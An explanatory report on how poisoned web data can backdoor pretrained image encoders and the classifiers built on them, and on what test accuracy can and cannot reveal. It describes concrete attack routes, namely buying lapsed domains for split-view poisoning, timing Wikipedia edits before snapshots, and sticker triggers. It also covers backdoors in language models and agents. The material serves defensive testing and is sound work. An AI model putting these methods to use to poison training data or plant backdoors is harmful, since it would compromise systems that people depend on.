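# Testing classifiers built on pretrained models whose training data may be poisoned

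## How poisoned web data reaches a classifier

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It threatens any system that learns from examples, including classifiers, which sort inputs such as emails or photographs into a fixed set of classes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

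Spam filter operators can inspect the mail their filter was trained on, but someone who builds an image classifier today often cannot inspect most of its training data. In that case, the builder downloads a pretrained model, which another organization has already trained on a large general dataset, and trains it further on a small dataset for the task at hand. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the result is called a downstream classifier. The general dataset is called inherited data. It may contain hundreds of millions of pictures scraped from the web, including a few planted by an attacker, and the builder has usually never seen them.

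A hypothetical company needs software that recognizes 40 kinds of road sign in pictures from a car's camera. Its engineers download a public image encoder that a laboratory pretrained on 400 million scraped image-text pairs, fine-tune it on their own labeled photographs of signs, and test the resulting classifier on 10,000 photographs not used in training. It labels 9,400 of them correctly, an accuracy of 94%. How far the company can rely on that figure depends partly on the scraped images, which nobody at the company has looked at.

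### The path of one photograph

An encoder is a model that turns an input into a list of numbers for other models to use. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a widely used method for training image encoders on web data. It trains two encoders together. In the notation of *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), an image encoder f_I turns each image x into a list of d numbers, f_I(x), and a text encoder f_T turns each caption t into a list of the same length, f_T(t). Both lists are points in the same d-dimensional space, so an image and a caption can be close together or far apart.

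Training runs through the dataset in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N ways of matching a picture with a caption, and N of these are the original pairs from the web. The procedure adjusts both encoders so that their outputs become more similar for the N original pairs and less similar for the other N² − N. With batches of 3,072 pairs, a realistic size, each step makes about 9.4 million comparisons. Captions take the place of class labels supplied by people, and the procedure doesn't check whether a caption accurately describes its picture.

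Suppose a driving school's website has a photograph of a stop sign, with the words "stop sign near our office" in the page's code. A crawler visits the page, and the maintainer of a dataset records the picture's web address together with those words. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large datasets publish an index of addresses and captions instead of copies of the pictures. A year later, the laboratory downloads whatever each address in the index returns on that day. Software then removes duplicates and does similar cleaning, but nobody reviews the pictures by hand, as Carlini and Terzis note in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021).

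The stop sign photograph appears once in each pass through the training data. Each time, it shifts the image encoder's weights slightly, so that the encoder places similar pictures closer to phrases like "stop sign". When training ends, the laboratory publishes the weights. The file that the road-sign company downloads contains the photograph's effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of 400 million other photographs, but not the photograph itself.

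The company then adds a classification layer. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, uses φ for the encoder and f for the added layer, so the finished classifier computes f(φ(x)). In the fine-tuning it describes, φ stays fixed and only f is trained on the company's photographs. Other teams update all the weights. It is easiest to see why inherited data matters when φ is fixed. If φ produces the same numbers for a stop sign with a sticker as for a speed-limit sign, no choice of f can separate the two, however many clean photographs the company collects.

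### Four aims of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both distinguish three aims of poisoning: general damage, errors on chosen inputs, and backdoors. NIST also describes attacks on a whole group of inputs, which deserve a separate category in testing.

The least targeted aim is to lower accuracy in general. In one early attack on a spam filter, researchers wrote training emails that counted as spam and filled them with words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocked more and more legitimate mail. A similar attack on the road-sign encoder might reduce the number of correct answers from 9,400 to 7,000, and the company would notice and pick another encoder. According to NIST, ordinary performance metrics usually expose such attacks. These metrics are much less useful for detecting attacks with other aims.

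An attacker may instead want the model to be wrong on one particular input. Carlini and Terzis showed how to do this to a CLIP-style model by planting data that paired one image with many captions describing something else, such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". Training matches images to their captions, so the model learns to associate that image with basketball. This attack is more of a worry for systems such as upload filters, where the attacker can submit the exact file used in the poisoning, than for road-sign classifiers, because a car's camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice.

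For the company, a group of inputs, such as all speed-limit signs in snow, is a more plausible target. NIST calls an attack on such a group subpopulation poisoning. The group's members may share recorded features or lie close together in the encoder's space. The attack also affects members that the attacker has never seen. NIST cites an impossibility result for defenses against such attacks. This report counts attacks on one input and attacks on a group as targeted poisoning, because both make the classifier fail on ordinary inputs that nobody has to tamper with.

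A backdoor does require tampering. It is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, word or feature. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). They took a set of US traffic-sign images, made copies of some stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector on all the images. The attack success rate, the share of stop signs with the square that the detector classified as speed-limit signs, was 90.3%. Its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with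 95% confidence.

With scraped data, captions take the place of labels. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes an attack in which the adversary adds a small patch to a few assorted pictures and gives them all captions for one target, such as "a photo of a banana". The encoder learns to associate the patch with bananas. An attacker interested in road signs would choose a different caption and perhaps a patch that looks like a sticker. If the encoder then gave any sign with the sticker a representation close to those of speed-limit signs, the company's classification layer would probably classify it as a speed-limit sign, even though the layer itself had not been poisoned.

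### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's items are already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get them there. Both depend much less on luck than publishing a misleading picture and hoping that a crawler picks it up, because the attacker knows beforehand which pages will enter the dataset, or when.

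Split-view poisoning exploits the time between indexing and download, when the content at an indexed address can change. Suppose a driving school whose picture is in the dataset closes and lets its web domain lapse. Whoever registers the domain next can put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the new picture with the caption that the maintainer recorded for the original.

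The new owner cannot change the captions, but this is only a mild handicap because many of the hundreds of millions of captions already contain the word an attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M, a public index of some 400 million captioned images from 2021. They replaced pictures only in their own copy, then trained an encoder on it. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions already named a wrong class with that image. Six of the ten were then misclassified as the wrong class. A parallel attempt to make harmless pictures trigger an image generator's filter for unsafe content worked on about nine in ten. One training run and twenty pictures are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they show that an attacker can succeed without controlling the captions.

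In 2023, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For at most 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. A table in the same paper lists minimums from 0.01% to 0.61%, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact percentages. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M, another large image-text index, took nearly a year to collect, so when it was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

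The download date matters to a tester because two laboratories can both name LAION-400M as their training data and have trained on different pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of its images had changed noticeably between its original release and August 2022. Most of these changes were presumably ordinary website upkeep, such as new photographs and resized files, so a changed picture is weak evidence of poisoning. The team also looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. In CC3M, a smaller dataset of captioned images, the one suspicious domain belonged to a squatter who served advertisements. They searched only for this kind of attack, and only in these two datasets.

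Frontrunning poisoning applies to datasets that copy a publicly editable source on a schedule. The main example is Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism there within minutes, but the people who assemble training data use snapshots, which Wikipedia produces twice a month in a predictable order. If someone edits a page just before the snapshot process reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later.

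Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They did not expect anyone to reach such numbers in practice, since Wikipedia can limit the rate of edits and block abusive users. The route matters most for language models, but it is also relevant to image encoders because some image-text datasets index many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

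After the team contacted their maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began providing hashes, fingerprints that show whether a downloaded picture differs from the original. The team also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check them. But LAION-400M's maintainers made its hashes optional, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had none. The team also notified Wikipedia about frontrunning. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

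NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with other security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, still treats both routes as viable threats. It adds that using models others have trained on compromised data is also dangerous. The road-sign company faces this risk because the makers of its encoder downloaded their pictures in 2022 without a hash check. Checking hashes now would not protect an encoder already trained on those pictures.

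### Two kinds of attacker

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain or times an edit so that it enters the training data controls only some of the training items. An honest laboratory chooses the architecture, writes the training code and runs it. The planted items have to get past automatic cleaning and take effect in a training run that the attacker can neither watch nor repeat. They are a small share of the data, and a tester can assume a number for them, called the poison budget. The attacker does not know who will later fine-tune the encoder, or for what.

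Someone who publishes whole web pages controls the captions as well as the pictures. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports that attacks through the text alone can succeed with relatively few planted samples. Pictures are still more practical to poison at web scale, according to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*.

A different attacker supplies the model file or alters it before it reaches the user. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg assumed such an attacker, who may change the training procedure in any way as long as the file has the architecture and accuracy the user expects. Within those limits, the attacker can use any amount of poison. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the attack worked when images with the trigger made up 10% of the training set, a thousand times the share of LAION-400M that 60 dollars would have bought. NIST describes other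 options for such an attacker, including backdoors that survive fine-tuning of the last few layers and backdoors in the network's structure.

*BadNets* also tests what happens when a victim fine-tunes a backdoored network. The experiment took a backdoored network for US signs, kept its image-processing layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from a clean original. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell by 13.3 points to 61.6%. The clean network's accuracy also fell, by 2.5 points to 70.2%, because a sticker hides part of the sign. This loss of accuracy is a much cruder effect than flipping nine stop signs in ten, but it persisted after retraining on data that contained no poison. The networks of 2017 were small by present standards, so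 these numbers should not be used to predict how a modern encoder would behave.

What a test can show depends on the type of attacker. An assumed poison budget, a hash check on the pictures, and any mathematical bound that counts poisoned training items limit only an attacker who plants web data, not someone who can write any weights they like into the file. Scans of the model and tests of the finished classifier are relevant to both attackers, because they examine what the company received. A malicious supplier still has an advantage, because they can run a published scan before release and adjust the model until it passes. The buyer of a lapsed domain can try out an attack on their own models but has no access to the laboratory's.

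The road-sign company cannot tell from the file alone which case it faces. A reputable laboratory may have trained on poisoned pictures and published a backdoored encoder without knowing it. A digital signature would show that the file came from that laboratory and that nobody had altered it since. That helps against a tampered download, but the signature would not show whether any of the 400 million pictures were poisoned.

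## What a test-set accuracy figure proves and what it leaves out

The road-sign company measured 94.0% accuracy on its 10,000 test photographs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.5% to 94.5%. If many testers repeated the measurement, each with 10,000 new photographs, about 95% of their intervals would contain the classifier's true accuracy. This holds even if the encoder's pretraining data was poisoned, as long as the test photographs are a fresh random sample of those the classifier will process in use, the attacker had no influence over them, and they were not used in training.

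### Why the interval holds for a poisoned classifier

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the argument. It starts from a finished classifier whose weights no longer change. Out of all the photographs it could meet in use, it gets some unknown share wrong. Langford calls this share the true error, c_D, where D is the distribution of photographs and their correct labels. For a photograph picked at random from D, the chance of a mistake is c_D, so each test photograph works like one flip of a biased coin. With m independent photographs, the probability of k or fewer mistakes is

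P(k or fewer) = Σ (m choose j) × c_D^j × (1 − c_D)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

The classifier made 600 mistakes on 10,000 test examples, so the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 5.5% to 6.5%. If the true rate were above this range, the chance of 600 or fewer mistakes would be below 2.5%, and the same is true of 600 or more mistakes if the rate were below it.

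The formula does not depend on how the classifier was trained. The theorem holds for every distribution and every classifier, including one designed by an attacker. Langford writes about two classes, but the calculation only counts right and wrong answers, so it works as well for 40 classes.

The conditions on the sample are harder to meet. According to Langford, the model's only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from D. Pictures from a car's camera can easily violate it. If the camera takes five pictures of each sign it passes, 10,000 pictures show only 2,000 signs, and a classifier that misreads one picture of a sign will probably misread the others too, so the interval is too narrow. The sample may also come from the wrong distribution, since photographs taken in July are poor evidence of accuracy in January. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that a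 NIST publication on statistical models makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The company needs an estimate of generalized accuracy.

Freshness means that whoever built the classifier finished it without knowledge of the test photographs. If the engineers fine-tuned 20 different encoders, tested them all on the same 10,000 photographs and reported the best result, some of that result is luck. Langford gives a simple formula for the margin of error, √(ln(2/δ) / 2m), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong and m is the number of test photographs. It is cruder than the binomial calculation and gives 1.4 points either way for a single classifier. For the best of 20, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 40, and the margin grows to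 1.8 points. This correction is small, but it only works if all 20 classifiers were complete before anyone looked at a test result and the test set was not used in training.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that testers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of the training dataset for testing. It also describes independent test sets for outside testers, and says that the final test needs data that nobody has used to train or validate the model. The company can guarantee this for its own fine-tuning but not for pretraining, because it has no list of the 400 million pretraining pictures.

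### Which attacks the score reveals

If poison makes the classifier worse on ordinary photographs, a fresh sample shows the lower accuracy. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared this kind of poisoning with backdoors in a small experiment. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. In one condition, they gave some of the training images random wrong labels. In the other, they added a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to some images and labeled them as zeros. These are the results with 20% of the training images poisoned:

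| Classifier | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, random wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The wrong labels lowered the accuracy of two of the classifiers by 5 to 7 points. They barely affected the random forest, so there was little damage for a test to find. The backdoor worked on nearly every image with the square, yet clean accuracy fell by about one point at most. The 18 backdoor conditions also included lower poison rates and pictures of clothing, and in three of them clean accuracy rose slightly. These are small models trained from scratch, with far more poison than someone who buys a few web domains could plant. But the pattern is the same as in *BadNets*,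 where the attack on stop signs lowered clean accuracy by less than a point.

The company also has no clean copy of its encoder to compare with, so it can't fill in the first column of this table. If poison had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96% to 94%, the engineers would see only the 94% and might conclude that road signs are difficult to classify. They would still be right to expect 94% accuracy in use.

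*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker as wanting errors on a target distribution and normal behavior on a collateral distribution. An attack on general accuracy has no collateral distribution, because every input is a target. With a backdoor, the collateral distribution is all ordinary data, and the target distribution is the same data with the trigger added. Testing a backdoored classifier on a random sample of ordinary photographs therefore measures its performance on the data where the attacker tried to preserve it.

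### How little a rare trigger changes the total

Let q be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, a the clean accuracy, and t the accuracy on triggered inputs. Overall accuracy is then

A = (1 − q)a + qt,

so the trigger lowers it by a − A = q(a − t). Suppose that one sign in a thousand has the attacker's sticker on it, and that the classifier gets 94% of ordinary signs right but only 3% of those with the sticker. With q = 0.001, a = 0.94 and t = 0.03, overall accuracy is 93.909%. The backdoor has cost 0.09 points, or about nine photographs in 10,000, while the confidence interval extends about 47 photographs on either side of 9,400. About one sign in 200 would need a sticker before the loss was as large as that margin.

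This example assumes that the test set contains stickered signs. Usually it contains none, because the company takes its photographs before anyone has put up a sticker. Then q is zero and the test measures a, whatever the value of t. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) likewise says that backdoors leave test accuracy unchanged because natural data are very unlikely to contain the trigger. After release, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears and where. A single sticker on a stop sign at a busy junction would affect every car that passed it but would barely change the average accuracy over all signs in the country.

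### Groups with too few test images

Poisoning aimed at a group of inputs needs no trigger, so a random sample will normally include some of the affected inputs, but there may be too few to change overall accuracy much. If speed-limit signs in snow make up 0.1% of what the camera sees, a test set of 10,000 photographs will contain about ten of them. Even if the classifier got all ten wrong, its overall accuracy would be only about 0.09 percentage points lower than if it handled them as well as other signs.

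A separate accuracy figure for the group is imprecise because it rests on only ten photographs. Even if the classifier gets all ten right, the test only rules out error rates above 26% with 95% confidence, because a classifier with a 26% error rate would have a 0.74^10, or about 5%, chance of doing the same. A classifier that misreads one snowy speed-limit sign in five would have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Langford warns against the textbook shortcut of treating errors as if they followed a bell curve. When there are no observed errors, this shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten photographs are enough to prove the classifier perfect.

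If a classifier makes no errors on m test examples, Langford's approximation puts its true error at no more than ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. To show that the error is below 1% at 95% confidence, the company needs about 300 photographs of the group, all classified correctly. A random sample would have to contain some 300,000 photographs to include that many, so it makes more sense to go out and photograph speed-limit signs in snow. To be 95% sure that its bounds hold for all 40 classes at once, the company needs about 665 photographs of each class, all classified correctly.

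Averaging over classes instead of photographs makes some failures easier to see. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes this macro-average for recall, the share of a class's members that the model finds. If the classifier failed completely on one of 40 classes, the macro-average would fall by more than two points, even if that class had only ten test photographs. But the group an attacker targets doesn't have to be a whole class. It could be a small part of one, such as speed-limit signs in snow, or a set of photographs that lie close together in the encoder's space but fit no named category.

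Sampling is practically no help when an attack targets a single photograph. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, say that targeted attacks leave no trace at the level of the distribution. They suggest that defenders identify the inputs most vulnerable to poisoning and protect those first. Their method ranks test examples by vulnerability, using only information from clean models. The company has no encoder that it knows to be clean, so it would have to use a ranking from other models, which might not apply to its own.

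### Test images that the encoder has already seen

A test photograph is not new to a classifier if it was in the pretraining data. This can happen without an attacker, because many public test sets are on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, measured the effect by running a duplicate detector on each test set and comparing accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the part without duplicates. The paper cautions that nobody could check how many duplicates the detector had missed among 400 million pictures, and that the duplicates might be easier or harder than the rest. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that this analysis found no overlap that significantly raised CLIP's accuracy on GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. That is reassuring for CLIP, but an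 encoder trained on other pictures needs its own check.

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for leaks in LAION-400M and other datasets. They ran every picture through a CLIP encoder and looked for the training pictures closest to each test picture. They counted two pictures as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. By this standard, LAION-400M contained matches for 4.6% of the test images from ImageNet and 10.7% of those from OpenImages, two standard collections of labeled photographs.

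An open version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images that had near-duplicates in LAION, against 53.5% of the remaining images. Its accuracy on the whole test set was 54.2%, so removing the near-duplicates lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Memorization may not explain the whole 14-point gap, because pictures that appear in several places on the web may show common objects in typical poses, which are easier for any model to classify.

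Leak rates also depend heavily on the definition of a duplicate. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) counted only copies with small shifts or crops and found that 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images had such a copy in LAION-400M. Ramos and colleagues used a looser definition that includes different photographs of the same object, but their search misses many real copies. When they cropped, rotated, recolored or otherwise altered pictures, only 16% of the altered copies reached a similarity of 0.95.

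A small leak can inflate a 94% accuracy score only slightly. Suppose 5% of the company's test photographs had leaked and the classifier got every one of them right. Its accuracy on the other 95% would be 93.7%, so the leak would have added 0.3 points. If the whole test set had leaked, the score would be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new photographs.

Searching for copies requires access to the pretraining data. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, that needs only the model. In one example, a photograph shows a speed limit sign that reads 35, and the model is asked for the speed limit. An image generator then redraws the scene with the same layout but a sign that reads 45. A model that can read the sign should answer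 correctly both times, while one that has memorized the original will tend to repeat the old answer. A drop in accuracy on the altered pictures suggests that test questions leaked into the training data.

To try this, Park and colleagues deliberately trained two models on the test questions. After three passes through the MMStar question set, one model's score on it rose from 62% to 99%. On the altered pictures, it scored 56%, while the original model scored 78%. The test flagged all six contaminated versions of the other model. An older method, which replaces the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones, missed all six.

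The evidence for leaks during pretraining is much weaker. Park and colleagues simulated one by mixing 765 test questions into a training set of 665,000 items and training for a single pass. The model's score on the original pictures did not rise. Its score on the altered ones was 1.8 points lower, a difference of eight pictures out of 440, which could easily be chance. A picture among 400 million would probably have an even smaller effect. The method also relies on altered pictures being no harder than the originals, so a badly drawn road sign could cause a false alarm. The company could avoid this by photographing different signs in the same places.

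Two reports from 2026 found small effects or none from overlap between pretraining data and test sets. For *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) examined by hand 20 test images that a similarity search had flagged. Each showed the same kind of scan from the same angle as its match, but of a different patient, with at most one doubtful case. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing overlapping items from a compact language model's benchmarks changed most scores by no more than 2.5 points, and several improved slightly.

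The most reliable protection is to use photographs that cannot have been in the pretraining data. NIST (2026) has launched a program that tests models on unpublished datasets kept inside its own environment. In July 2026, the program had three tests and results from one model. A company can do something similar by taking its own test photographs after the encoder's release and keeping them off the web. This also prevents a malicious supplier from making sure the encoder does well on those particular photographs.

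### Wrong and poisoned test labels

Accuracy measures how often the classifier's answers match the test labels, even if those labels are wrong. If the company scraped its test pictures and captions from the same websites as the pretraining data, an attacker may have written some of the labels. The split-view attack that Carlini and colleagues described works on any list of web addresses, whether the pictures are used for training or testing.

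Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 test photographs show a sign with the attacker's sticker and have the attacker's label, "speed limit". A backdoored classifier gives that answer on 97% of them, and the test counts each one as correct. If the classifier gets 94% of the other photographs right, it scores 94.0% overall. With the true labels on those 50 photographs, it would have scored 93.5%, so the poisoned labels hide even this small sign of the backdoor. Splitting one scraped pool into training and test sets automatically causes this problem, because poison in the pool ends up in both sets.

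An attacker can use a benchmark to make poisoned data attractive. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who supply either a benchmark or training data offered as a way to raise a benchmark score. The experiments used two small language models and three text tasks. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the score rose and the model acquired a backdoor, with attack success rates between 82% and 100%. For two of the tasks, the baseline was the same model before any further training, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced part of the gain. The results are still a good reason not to treat a higher score as a sign of clean data.

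Honest labeling mistakes are far more common than poisoned labels, and they show that accuracy can barely change even when many individual results do. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet pictures that models often get wrong. When corrected labels replaced the originals, one model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, although 26% of the predictions originally scored as wrong were right and 13% of those scored as right were wrong. Label errors also spread to new test sets derived from ImageNet, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that these sets have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own.

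Wrong labels in the training data can reduce accuracy more on particular images. Ramos and colleagues found 778 ImageNet validation images that also appeared in the training set with a different label. A standard network classified 29% of them correctly, compared with 83% of randomly selected images. It had apparently learned the other label, much as it would in a targeted attack. Some of these images may also be ambiguous, which would explain both the conflicting labels and part of the low accuracy.

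The company's staff can easily label 10,000 photographs of road signs. They should do this without seeing the classifier's answers or suggestions from a related encoder, because a person who only confirms suggestions may accept an error that the backdoor produced.

### Figures to ask for

An auditor who receives only "94% accurate" should ask for three separate figures, each with the number of photographs behind it.

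Clean accuracy is measured on the random sample. The company should state when and where it took the photographs, how many different signs they show, who labeled them, and how many classifiers it tested on them. These details determine whether the interval from 93.5% to 94.5% is justified.

The company should report accuracy for every class and also for conditions such as snow, darkness and partly hidden signs. It will need to take extra photographs for rare groups, and should leave these out of the overall figure because they would make snow look more common than it is. "10 of 10" is more informative than "100%", because the auditor can use it to work out the 26% upper bound on the error rate.

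To measure the attack success rate, the company has to make its own test photographs with a trigger added. When Khan and Abusager computed the rate, they left out images already in the attacker's target class. Otherwise, if the target class were speed-limit signs, every speed-limit sign the classifier recognized correctly would count as a successful attack. The company should report the rate separately for each trigger and target class, and describe the trigger's color, size and position. A result for a yellow square at the bottom of a stop sign applies only to that trigger, and the attacker may have chosen a different one.

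## How much poison to assume

The road-sign company has to choose a poison budget, the number of planted pictures to assume, before it can judge any method of searching for poison. A method that finds 40,000 planted pictures among 400 million may fail when there are only 300. The choice depends on how many planted pictures an attack needs and how many an attacker could get into the training set.

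Researchers have usually given both numbers as percentages. A percentage makes sense for the number of pictures an attacker can plant, since someone who buys the same share of lapsed domains in a larger index gets more pictures. But it is misleading for the number an attack needs, if that number stays about the same as datasets grow. Three hundred pictures are 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million but only 0.000075% of the company's 400 million pairs. A tester who dismissed every attack below 0.001% of those pairs would ignore attackers with almost 4,000 pictures.

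### The near-constant-number study

The main evidence for using a count comes from language models. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining data up to that time, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

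Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

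Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

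Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The training set also contained correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labeled 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised the figure to 60.5%.

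Their explanation is that every digit from 0 to 4 in the first training set had a patch, so the classifier could associate the label "7" with either the digit or the patch. The clean images showed that the patch was responsible. Ordinary photographs of stop signs might likewise help an encoder to associate a wrong caption with a sticker, but this is an extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning, not pretraining. They also found in one of their language-model experiments that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

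A percentage remains the better measure for poison that lowers a model's quality in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of language models' training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned text, so doubling the share multiplies Δ by about 2^a. Both C and a changed with model size and training time. The road-sign company doesn't need to assume an amount of poison for this kind of attack, because its classifier's accuracy on fresh photographs already includes the damage.

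### Harder behaviors and later training

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could want, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Later training can also weaken or remove a backdoor. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in small tests by Souly and colleagues, backdoors from pretraining did not survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

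*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behavior, in which an agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) downloads and runs an attacker's script when it meets a trigger. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then put them through the rest of the training process, three stages on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked in any of five runs. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

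Poisoning 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, had a much larger effect. In the largest model, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was one that could occur naturally, a file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols.

These results limit the 250-document finding but don't refute it, because Hu and colleagues changed both the behavior and the later training. Their low-dose results also come from single runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage explains that pattern. It may be noise, because three training runs of the middle model with 0.1% poison gave results ranging from 0.3% to 9.4%.

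Making an image encoder represent pictures containing a sticker much like pictures of speed-limit signs is a simple attack, closer to making a language model produce gibberish after a trigger than to making it run a script. The company can therefore reasonably base its poisoning budget on a count of poisoned examples, but it should not apply the figure of 250 from text to images.

### Poisoning rates for image encoders

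Attacks on image-text models have needed little poison since the first study of them in 2021. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis planted images in CC3M, a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures, and trained CLIP-style models on it. With 300 planted images, or 0.01% of the dataset, a small patch set off the backdoor about half the time. They measured this with zero-shot classification, in which the model chooses the class whose description best matches a picture. Three planted copies of one particular image made the model misread that image in 40% of trials. In a dataset of 15 million pictures, 15 copies succeeded 20% of the time.

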